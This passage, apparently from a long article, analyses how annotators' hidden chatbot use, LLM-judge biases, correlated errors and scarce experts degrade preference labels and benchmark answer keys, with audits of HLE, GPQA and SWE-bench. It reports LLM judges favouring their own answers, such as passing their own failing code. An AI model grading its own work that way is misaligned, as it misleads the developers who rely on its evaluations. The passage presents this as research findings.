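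Suppose the developer's model picks the better answer on 900 of 1,000 pairs and a physician on 850. The physician is right on 60 of the 100 pairs that the model gets wrong, and wrong on 110 of the 900 that it gets right. The physician's labels differ from the model's on 170 pairs, and reviewing those pairs would uncover 60 of the model's mistakes. If the physician secretly submits the same model's choices instead, the labels' accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, but they never differ from the model's choices, so they uncover none of its mistakes.

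Benchmarks have a similar problem when a model writes the answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Weaker models scored too high because the key contained some of the same mistakes, and stronger models scored too low because they lost marks for correct answers where the key was wrong. If an annotator has last year's chatbot write an answer key, a better model will lose marks on questions that it gets right and the chatbot got wrong.

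### Biases that come with the model's verdict

An LLM judge is a language model that grades other models' answers. An annotator who submits a chatbot's verdict is using one, and the label reflects the chatbot's biases.

One bias in language model labels is a preference for length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. Longer answers may deserve some of that rise because they can be more complete. But the paper also cites an experiment in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions.

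LLM judges can also favor the answer they see first. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on 1,000 pairs with a known better answer. All nine showed some preference for the answer labeled A, even though the instructions warned against it. If every annotator sees the two answers in the same order, this bias can push all their labels toward the same answer.

A third bias, self-preference, is a tendency to favor text that the judge itself wrote. Ansari and colleagues measured it by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer:

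self-preference = average place from the other seven judges − place from the answer's own model

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges put them at about 4.7. Showing the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so they seem to respond to style or content rather than to the name. A model that has learned a false rule about spacing doses may use it both to write an answer and to judge it, and so rank that answer highly. Physicians had not finished their own review of the answers, so the study can't yet show which judges were closer to the truth.

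Other evidence on self-preference is mixed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that earlier measures counted a strong model's deserved wins as bias. The formula above avoids that mistake because it compares different judges on the same answer. But Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference when they tested three leading models on four of their medical tasks.

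Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference varied widely between models, even when a computer could check the correct verdict. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with human-written rubrics, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, although some models were harsher on their own answers than on others'. An annotator who uses a chatbot to compare a developer's product with a rival's could therefore get a biased verdict if the chatbot is one of the two products.

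### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model trained on text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model on 30,000 answers each, with a different large model, the copy's teacher, writing the answers for each. The teachers then judged contests between the copies. The study's score measures how much better each copy did when judged by its own teacher than by the other copy's teacher. If each teacher gave its own copy 60% of the wins and the other teacher gave that copy 40%, the score would be 20%, because 60% is a fifth more than the average of 50%.

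The score was 23.6% for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 but close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the effect depends on the pair of models. The effect grew with the share of model-written text in the training data and had no clear threshold below which it disappeared. When asked, the judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a simple classifier trained on the students' answers identified the right student 82% of the time.

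When the large models supplied only preference labels, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. An annotator who has a chatbot write "golden outputs" therefore probably passes on more of its habits than one who copies its choice between two outputs. The models in this experiment are now old, so newer ones may give different figures.

### Mistakes that different chatbots share

Annotators who secretly use different companies' chatbots can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

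*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in a single field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

Recent models share errors when they grade, too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right on 91% to 93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean errors on exactly the same pairs. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

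effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × error correlation)

For the three models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 votes. This number measures how much independent information the votes contain and does not directly predict how often the majority is right.

People also share errors, but apparently less than models do. Kohli estimated that nine models were worth about two independent votes on questions about the meaning of sentences, while ten human annotators were worth four to six. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Neither comparison used paid specialists, who may share more mistakes than the general public because they learned from the same textbooks.

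### One wrong answer and three votes

Current chatbots probably know that warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole interact dangerously, so this invented example stands for a rarer interaction. If three physicians answer the question separately, each has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong Answer B, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will choose it only once in 1,000 such questions. The supplier would then have good reason to trust a unanimous vote.

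Now suppose that all three paste the question into the same chatbot. It picks B, which is longer and warmer, and all three submit B. Each also asks for an explanation, and the chatbot gives each a differently worded paragraph saying that spacing the doses lets the patient take both drugs. The supplier records a unanimous verdict with three supporting arguments, although the only judgment came from the chatbot, not from a physician.

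The reward model learns from the three votes for B to score such answers higher, and training then rewards the developer's chatbot for giving similar advice about other drugs.

Using different chatbots would help less than it seems. Suppose each is wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues measured. If the first chatbot wrongly picks B, the chance that the second does too is about 60% (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92), compared with 8% if their errors were independent. If two physicians delegate and the third notices the danger, B still wins two votes to one, but the split gives someone a reason to recheck the pair.

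### Delegating, checking a draft and polishing

The physicians in that example delegated the whole judgment. Using a chatbot to polish the explanation is a much milder problem, and it doesn't affect a reward model that learns only from the letter.

Polishing by a chatbot matters more when the text is the product. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style while keeping the meaning. The leakage score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for much of the effect. If a physician writes an accurate ideal answer and a chatbot rewrites it, the answer may keep every medical fact but still train the developer's model to write in the chatbot's style. A judge model related to the chatbot could then score the developer's model too highly.

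Labels are harder to assess when a chatbot drafts the verdict and the annotator checks it, because the result depends on how often the annotator overrules a bad draft. An annotator can truthfully say they checked every label and still have missed most of the mistakes. Suppose the chatbot is wrong on 10 of 100 pairs. A physician who catches 6 of those mistakes but wrongly changes 2 good verdicts submits 6 errors, 4 fewer than the chatbot made. A tired physician who catches only 1 and changes nothing else submits 9 errors, all of which other users of the chatbot may repeat.

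There is little direct evidence on how often paid annotators correct such drafts. The closest is the hospital study by Bassett and colleagues, in which the most senior specialists reviewed 20 cases where the first human panels and the models disagreed most. The specialists tended to side with the models. The models may have been right, but the specialists could see the models' diagnoses, and a persuasive answer may have swayed some of them. They also had to decide between two diagnoses, whereas an annotator who checks a single draft may see no competing answer.

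### Why secret use is worse than disclosed use

If an annotator hides that a language model produced a label, the buyer may pay a specialist's rate for something its own software could have produced almost for free.

Disclosure also lets the buyer choose a suitable model and correct its errors. Buckley and colleagues trained an open model on physicians' scores from just 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points. The buyer cannot do this when an annotator pastes tasks into a general chatbot without disclosing it. If the buyer believes the resulting labels are a physician's, it may use them to train or test its own judge. The judge would then learn to imitate the chatbot and appear to match an expert.

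When annotators hide their use of a language model, they also hide the risk of preference leakage. A developer can choose a judge from another model family if it knows that GPT wrote its training answers. If it thinks physicians wrote them, it has no reason to avoid a GPT judge, and may mistake that judge's preference for a familiar style as evidence of better medical knowledge.

The buyer will also overestimate how much evidence it has. Hossain and colleagues tested this with ten judges built from five small open models. They repeatedly sampled 100 pairs from one category and found a statistically significant difference between two systems in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as a single observation. A buyer who knows that several votes came from models can make that correction, but if the use of models is hidden, the votes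 look like the independent opinions of several experts.

Agreement among annotators may not reveal that one of them is using a language model. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one member of a group of human annotators with an LLM and measured whether the group's agreement changed. On film ratings, it changed so little that they judged the model statistically indistinguishable from a person. They could not establish this for political fact-checks. Annotators who secretly use a model may therefore be especially hard to detect on questions of taste, such as which of two correct answers about warfarin has the kinder tone.

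## Why checking fails when few experts are available

A supplier that doubts one physician's label can put the same question to other physicians and take a majority vote. Suppose three physicians each pick the better of two answers on 85% of drug-interaction pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

majority accuracy = 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939

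A majority vote of three physicians is right on 93.9% of pairs, and a vote of five equally accurate physicians would be right on 97.3%. These figures hold whether mistakes come from ignorance, tiredness or a chatbot, as long as the physicians' mistakes are unrelated. But the method requires three qualified people for every question, and for a rare disease or a narrow branch of physics the supplier may have only one or two.

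### What one, two and three raters reveal

The table applies the same assumptions to 10,000 pairs.

| Raters per pair | Pairs on which they disagree | Wrong labels without any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1,500 |
| 2 | 2,550 | 225 |
| 3 | 3,825 | 34 |

With one rater, the supplier has 1,500 wrong labels and no way to tell them from the other 8,500. A second rater exposes most of the errors, but the supplier doesn't know which rater is right. If it picks one label at random from each disputed pair, the final labels are still only 85% accurate.

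A third rater breaks the tie, but a two-to-one majority is only as reliable as a single physician. The dissenting vote cancels one of the majority's votes, so the majority is right on 85% of those pairs. Unanimous votes are much more reliable and are wrong on only 34 of 6,175 pairs.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often each rater errs without knowing any correct answers. They wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), which calls the method a workhorse of crowdsourcing. It runs in a loop:

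1. Guess the correct labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with those guesses to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

This needs three raters because the agreement rate between two doesn't determine how accurate each one is. Suppose the first physician is right on 95% of pairs and the second on 85%, whichever answer is correct. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 81.5% of pairs. The supplier sees only that 81.5%, and would see the same figure if one physician were always right and the other were right 81.5% of the time, or if both were right about 90% of the time. Kappa can't distinguish these cases either.

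A third physician adds two more agreement rates, and three rates are enough to work out three accuracies:

(2 × first physician's accuracy − 1)² = a × b / c

Here a, b and c are each twice an agreement rate minus 1, where the rates are between the first and second physicians, the first and third, and the second and third, respectively. If the third physician is also right on 85% of pairs, a and b are 0.63 and c is 0.49. The right side of the equation is then 0.81, so the first physician's accuracy is 95%.

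The full method estimates more quantities because a rater can make two kinds of mistake. A physician who checks answers for dangerous advice may miss a dangerous one or flag a safe one, and the two error rates can differ. The true share of dangerous answers is also unknown, so with n raters giving yes-or-no labels, the method has 2n + 1 unknowns to estimate. The raters can vote in 2ⁿ patterns, and because the patterns' shares add up to 100%, the supplier observes 2ⁿ − 1 independent quantities.

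| Raters | Independent quantities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this yes-or-no version and explains why three raters are enough. The raters must do better than chance, because the equations would fit equally well with every label reversed. Their errors must also be independent, meaning that for a given correct label, one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely.

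With three raters, estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven quantities, so none are left to test whether the raters' errors are independent. The next table shows what happens if the supplier wrongly assumes they are. The first physician is still right on 95% of pairs and the other two on 85%, but in the last two columns those two share some or all of their errors.

| | Unrelated errors | Error correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
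|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third physicians agree | 74.5% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of the first | 95.0% | 86.5% | 81.5% |
| Estimated accuracy of the second and third | 85.0% | 93.2% | 100% |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, the method ranks the best physician last because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. If two physicians share a false belief about spacing doses, each makes the other look accurate, and the one who knows better looks careless. Two annotators who paste the task into the same chatbot would have the same effect.

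The method also needs many labels. If the first two physicians have only 50 pairs in common, their measured agreement of 81.5% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Finer scales require even more labels because the number of unknowns per rater grows with the square of the number of categories, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Three raters have 7 unknowns with two categories and 64 on a five-point scale.

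Expert projects often lack that much overlap. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, point out that a person fact-checking long documents can complete only a few, and that many datasets omit annotators' identities. Without identities, nobody can estimate an individual's error rates. Their test of whether a model can replace a human annotator works without identities, but it still needs at least three human labels for every item.

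### Three raters who count as one and a half

The formula by which Kohli's nine model judges amount to about two independent votes also applies to people. If the errors of any two of n raters have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this from the variance of an average, which is how much the average would vary if one repeated the vote on new questions. Averaging n votes divides the variance by n if their errors are unrelated. Correlated errors make the variance 1 + (n − 1) × ρ times as large as it would be with unrelated errors, because the same mistake enters the average more than once. The effective number is the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance.

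| Actual raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Three raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent raters. Adding more raters with the same correlation can't raise that number above 2, because the limit is 1 divided by the correlation.

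Small correlations matter too. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many judgments a buyer needs. At a correlation of 0.2, six raters are equivalent to three independent ones, and at one-third or above, no number of raters is enough. A supplier with only four qualified toxicologists can't solve this by hiring, and if all four trained under the same professor, the correlation may be high.

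Raters can make the same errors even if they didn't have the same teacher. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a label into parts due to the item, the person and the occasion, such as a tired evening. If the item is difficult or ambiguous, competent people who have never met can make the same mistake. Raters who work together can also make similar errors, as may have happened with the students who labeled Setswana tweets almost simultaneously.

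Suppose that the three physicians are each right on 95% of easy pairs but only 45% of hard ones, and that a fifth of pairs are hard. Each is still right on 85% of pairs overall, but their majority vote is right on 87.9% instead of 93.9%. On the hard pairs, which are the kind developers hire experts to judge, the majority vote is right only 42.5% of the time. That is slightly less often than one physician alone, and adding more physicians would lower the figure further.

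*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows that the gain from a majority vote also depends on how raters share errors. In the example with hard pairs, the error correlation is 0.31. It would also be 0.31 if all three physicians copied one person's vote on 31% of pairs and judged the rest independently, but the majority would then be right on 91.1% of pairs. A supplier therefore needs to know why its raters share errors as well as how strongly those errors are correlated.

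### Gold questions and reviewers need experts too

If only three people understand a subject, they have to write the gold questions, check them and produce the labels. The gold questions are then a poor test of these annotators, because they already know the answers.

Luck also strongly affects who passes when there are few gold questions, as in Palermo's ten-answer qualification test. Suppose a supplier has 20 gold questions and requires 17 correct answers. An annotator who is right 70% of the time would have about an 11% chance of passing, while one who is right 85% of the time would have about a 35% chance of failing. A larger set takes up hours that the same experts could spend labeling.

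Mistakes in the answer key also distort annotators' scores. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, an annotator who gets every question right scores 90%. If the key's author wrongly believes that spacing doses prevents drug interactions, an annotator with the same belief scores higher than one who knows better. The supplier may then remove the better annotator.

The shortage also affects reviewers, because the supplier usually recruits them from the same pool as the annotators. Suppose the annotators and a reviewer are each right 85% of the time, and the reviewer judges 10,000 labels afresh and has the final say. The reviewer corrects 1,275 of the 1,500 wrong labels but overturns 1,275 of the 8,500 correct ones, so 1,500 labels are still wrong. An equally skilled reviewer improves accuracy only if a third expert settles the disagreements.

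When a supplier can't find three specialists, it may fill the panel with weaker raters. Suppose a specialist who is right 95% of the time votes with two general physicians who are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right on 88.9% of pairs, so the supplier would do better to use the specialist's answers alone. With enough pairs labeled by all three, Dawid and Skene's method could estimate these accuracies and give the specialist's vote more weight. If the general physicians share errors, the method may give the specialist's vote less weight instead.

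The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organized Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimated that experts disputed 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough. A single reviewer sometimes knew something the others had missed. A majority rule discards such objections, but counting every objection also includes the dissenters' mistakes.

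### What later audits found in expert-built benchmarks

Benchmarks offer a rare view of how well expert checking works, because outsiders can recheck the published questions. Suppliers keep most training labels private.

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field were right 65% of the time, while skilled people from outside the field were right 34% of the time after spending more than half an hour on average with web access. GPQA Diamond, the best-known part, contains the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

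Several groups have rechecked HLE. The research organization FutureHouse examined its biology and chemistry questions in 2025 (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all the subjects for *HLE-Verified*, a project at the Chinese company Alibaba. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists recheck the physics questions that one leading model had failed.

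SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks that a computer grades by running tests on the model's code. OpenAI released it in 2024 after engineers screened 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI reported its own recheck of the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

| Benchmark | Checkers per question before release | Checkers per question in the audit | Result |
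|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 2 experts, who both had to be right | – | No known error rate |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 1 to 3 in the first round | People and AI tools | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| HLE, all subjects | 1 to 3 in the first round | 2 expert teams per repair, then a final decision | 668 passed, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| HLE, physics | 1 to 3 in the first round | 1 or 2, plus a third if they disagreed | 86 faulty of 98 |
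| SWE-bench Verified | 3 engineers | At least 6 engineers | 59.4% faulty of 138 |

The percentages aren't comparable, because the auditors chose their questions differently. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and such tasks are more likely to be faulty. 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of all 500 are faulty. The 86 faulty physics questions are about 43% of the 202 text-only questions in that part of HLE. The true share could be higher, because nobody rechecked the 104 questions that the model had answered "correctly".

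Some of the 1,143 revisions in HLE-Verified changed only the explanation, so that total is not a count of wrong answers either. But wrong answers were common. In all five subjects that Zhai and colleagues repaired, an incorrect answer was the main defect among revised questions with a faulty answer, ahead of incomplete, vague or badly formatted answers.

### Why the checks missed so much

These audits point to weak checking, not fraud. The faults they describe are slips and omissions of the kind that honest experts make.

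HLE's first reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. One physics question that passed their review asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where each angle is the separation between two stars. The answer key gave −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, and a reader who remembered school trigonometry could have rejected the key without knowing any relativity. The correct answer is 2 − √2. The question's writer had derived the right expression and then made an arithmetic mistake.

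Other faults are harder to see because the checker is an expert. A question in CritPt, another physics benchmark that Ansari, Sun and colleagues audited, asked for an energy without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give results that differ by a factor of four. A reviewer who uses the same convention as the question's author may assume it without noticing that the question doesn't specify one, and so may a second reviewer from the same research community.

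The errors in SWE-bench Verified came mostly from the tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. Experienced programmers are much easier to find than specialists in blood clotting, so using three checkers per task can fail even when experts aren't scarce.

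OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200.

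Selecting questions for difficulty raises the share with wrong answer keys. HLE's organizers wanted questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong key looks like a hard one. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but never match a wrong key. Of every 1,000 submissions, the models fail 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so 21% of the questions they fail are faulty. This can also happen when a supplier pays annotators only for questions that stump a model.

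### When the auditors also run out of experts

The filter behind GPQA Diamond should work well if validators' errors are unrelated. Suppose 10% of the original keys were wrong, each validator is right 65% of the time, and wrong choices are spread evenly over the other three options. A wrong key would survive only if both validators picked the same wrong option as the author, so about 0.4% of the remaining keys would be wrong. However, the filter would also reject more than half of the sound questions, and it offers little protection against a mistake that the author and both validators share.

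No audit appears to have measured GPQA's error rate. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for faulty questions in many benchmarks by studying which models failed them, but treated GPQA's answers as correct because non-experts could not reliably judge them. Its method still flagged six of 165 GPQA questions. On questions like these, weak models guessed, while strong models converged on the same option, which the answer key marked wrong. The key could be at fault, or the question could include a well-designed wrong option that misleads strong models, and it takes a specialist to tell which.

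Experts later built a modified version of GPQA Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), using 191 of the 198 questions. They noted that for several of these, an original validator had expressed doubt about the answer. This is a small reason to doubt the dataset's answers, but it isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

The HLE audits ran into the same shortage of experts. Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, marked as uncertain. Some depended on unstated assumptions or unresolved disputes between experts, and others needed knowledge the team lacked. For each question, the team noted what kind of specialist could settle it.

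Ansari, Sun and colleagues had a large team of physicists at Yale and elsewhere, but still skipped 14 of CritPt's 70 problems for lack of people and expertise. Across HLE and three other benchmarks, 54 of the 250 questions they audited had only one reviewer. Two reviewers checked each of the other 196, and they disagreed on 56 (28.6%) about whether the fault lay with the question, the automatic grader or the model. In 34 of those 56 cases, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model.

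AI tools help fill gaps in expert checking, but they can reintroduce shared errors. The physicists who reviewed HLE saw an AI-written preliminary review of each question. Those who worked on CritPt had no official answers and derived their own, and they could use AI if they verified the result. Zhai and colleagues used models' repeated attempts as one sign that an answer key might be wrong. If the experts deferred to the models too readily, some "corrected" keys could contain the models' own mistakes and inflate their scores.

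### Why a small pool can still be better

Recruiting more widely is not necessarily the right response to a shortage of experts. A majority vote needs 15 raters who are each right 70% of the time to match one specialist who is right 95% of the time, even if the raters' errors are unrelated. Real raters who share gaps in their training make correlated errors, so their majority vote may never match the specialist, however many are recruited.

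The physics audit offers some evidence for small, well-chosen pools. One of its benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark, has 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, written by researchers in that field. Ansari, Sun and colleagues gave each question to a single specialist, who outlined an approach before reading the official solution. These specialists found faults in 30 of the questions and repaired all but one of those. They also judged 21 of the 56 CritPt problems they reviewed to be faulty. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, which supports the finding that many of the problems were flawed.

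This was not a controlled comparison between small and large pools. The auditors had more time than HLE's first reviewers, and they could compare the official solution with the answers of strong models, which often helps locate mistakes. A larger pool with the same time and material might have done as well. The much higher scores that models got on the repaired benchmarks can't confirm the specialists' verdicts, because the specialists wrote the new answer keys.

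A buyer who relies on one excellent specialist per question may get better labels but be unable to show that they are better. The 50 CMT-Benchmark questions did not get a second independent review. If specialists in that field disagreed as often as the physicists who reviewed the other benchmarks in pairs, a second reviewer would have reached a different verdict on about 14 of the questions.

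## How the three failures add to one another

A shortage of experts weakens the checks on labels and may also make bad labels more common. Suppose a supplier has too few blood specialists and gives the warfarin question to a general physician. The question arrives at 9 p.m., after the physician has waited all day for work, and the time limit is short. Unsure of the answer, the physician asks a chatbot and submits its choice. Missing expertise, fatigue and an LLM all contributed to that label.

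Chew and colleagues found evidence that the item, the person and the occasion all contribute to errors in judgments about sentence meaning. Their model adds these parts together, so it assumes that a bad evening adds as much error to a specialist's labels as to an impostor's. That assumption fails when annotators turn to a chatbot because they are tired or don't know the subject, since the chatbot's error then replaces their own.

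### Which links have evidence

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity loosens vetting | Plausible | One large expert program reportedly skipped degree checks, but nobody has shown that scarcity was the reason |
| Scarcity lengthens experts' hours | Untested | One worker reported 16-hour days, but on a project that may have had hundreds of people |
| Time pressure leads to LLM use | Documented in individual cases | Annotators and peer reviewers give it as a reason |
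| Missing expertise leads to LLM use | Plausible | Both problems appeared in the same program, but not provably in the same people |
| Fatigue leads to LLM use | Plausible | No measurements |
| Reviewers face the same pressures | Partly documented | Many reviewers are contractors too, but their error rates are unknown |

A supplier that can't find enough specialists can turn work away, give more work to the few it has, or accept weaker candidates. The last looks likely, especially since rare expertise raises the share of impostors among applicants. But Scale AI's Bulba Experts program is weak evidence that scarcity causes this, because a supplier might skip degree checks to save money.

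The link from scarcity to long hours is even weaker. The worker who told Dzieza about working several 16-hour days was on a project that may have had hundreds or even thousands of people, and annotators on another project raced one another for tasks. Deadlines and uneven demand probably explain these hours better than a shortage of people. A specialist wanted by several suppliers may even be able to refuse late work.

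There is better evidence that time pressure leads to LLM use. The retail specialist who turned to chatbots as her target time shrank also switched off the tracking software and had a chatbot check whether her request sounded AI-generated. Her account is direct evidence of a motive, but it comes from only one person.

Unqualified people have an obvious reason to use a chatbot, and the non-programmers whom Danilova and colleagues paid for correct answers looked things up when they could. Scale's documents describe both unqualified contributors and ChatGPT-written reasoning, but don't show that the same people were responsible for both. Qualified people use LLMs too, as the ICML reviewers did. The fired contractor who told Cox about needing "a little boost" also felt no joy in the work, so boredom could explain that need as well as fatigue could.

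Reviewers could stop much of this if they worked independently. According to Cox, the rules on OpenAI projects forbid reviewers from using AI, even for translation or grammar. This suggests that someone considered the risk, but it isn't evidence that reviewers break the rule. If they did, many more errors would get through. Of 1,000 labels from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, 100 are wrong. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time would dispute 85 of those when judging independently, but none if they consulted the same chatbot and accepted its answers.

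No public study appears to have measured all three failures in one pool of paid experts. Their separate rates aren't enough to work out the total share of affected labels, because that also depends on how much the failures overlap. If each failure independently affected a fifth of labels, 51% of labels would be free of all three (0.8³). If all three affected the same fifth, 80% would be. At fixed rates, more overlap leaves more labels unaffected, but when one failure causes another, it does harm by raising the other's rate.

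### Unpaid waiting and shrinking targets

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 US data workers. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, so eight unpaid hours of waiting would lower the real rate to about $11.76 an hour.

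More than half of the respondents who had an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Many workers must therefore be both rushed and undertrained. The union campaigns for better conditions, and pay of $15 an hour suggests that few respondents were specialists. The survey did not measure label accuracy.

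Better-paid annotators describe similar uncertainty. In an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), a television writer describes getting and losing work on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Talking to a reviewer meant waiting in line on a video call that ran around the clock. A screenwriter told Dzieza about waiting five weeks for a project that managers kept saying was about to start. After such a wait, an annotator has good reason to accept any task that appears, even one outside their field, and to keep working when tired.

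Some workers responded by hiding how long the work took. One of Dzieza's interviewees turned off the tracking software while reading instructions, and worked unpaid after passing the target time. The supplier's records would then show a short, efficient session. The supplier might lower the target again as a result, and anyone who used those records to study fatigue would underestimate the hours worked.

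Monitoring can also discourage careful reading. *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) describes software on an AI training platform that seemed to treat mouse movement as work. Workers whose productivity score fell below 65% risked restricted access to tasks. Salomons began habitually moving the mouse while reading, and eventually stopped taking tasks that involved reading or video. The platform mostly offered work with images, but a similar score would penalize a physician comparing two long answers, because that task is nearly all reading. Conscientious readers would then avoid such tasks, and more of them would go to people who skim.

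Conditions like these affect many annotators at once. A deadline announced at 6 p.m. can lead several hundred people to adopt the same habits that evening, so their lapses end up in the same batch. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a few suppliers employ much of the workforce, under common schedules, tools and policies. In their example, with a modest error correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among annotators who produce preference labels.

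### Two raters and one chatbot

A small model shows how the failures can mislead a supplier that trusts agreement. It rests on these assumptions:

- Every question has two possible answers, and the supplier picks two raters at random.
- Of the labels made without an LLM, 60% come from rested experts who are right 85% of the time, 20% from tired experts (78%) and 20% from unqualified people (70%). Their average accuracy is 80.6%.
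- Mistakes made without an LLM are unrelated to one another and to the chatbot's mistakes.
- All LLM-written labels come from the same chatbot, so they are identical on any given question. They are right 75% of the time.
- Whether a rater uses the chatbot does not depend on the question or on the other rater.

If neither rater uses an LLM, both are right on 64.96% of questions (0.806²) and both are wrong on 3.76% (0.194²). The table gives the same figures for the other combinations and shows how common each combination is when 20% or 60% of all labels are LLM-written.

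| LLM-written labels in the pair | Share of pairs at 20% | Share of pairs at 60% | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 16% | 64.96% | 3.76% |
| One | 32% | 48% | 60.45% | 4.85% |
| Two | 4% | 36% | 75% | 25% |

When 20% of labels are LLM-written, the totals are:

both right = 0.64 × 0.6496 + 0.32 × 0.6045 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.6392

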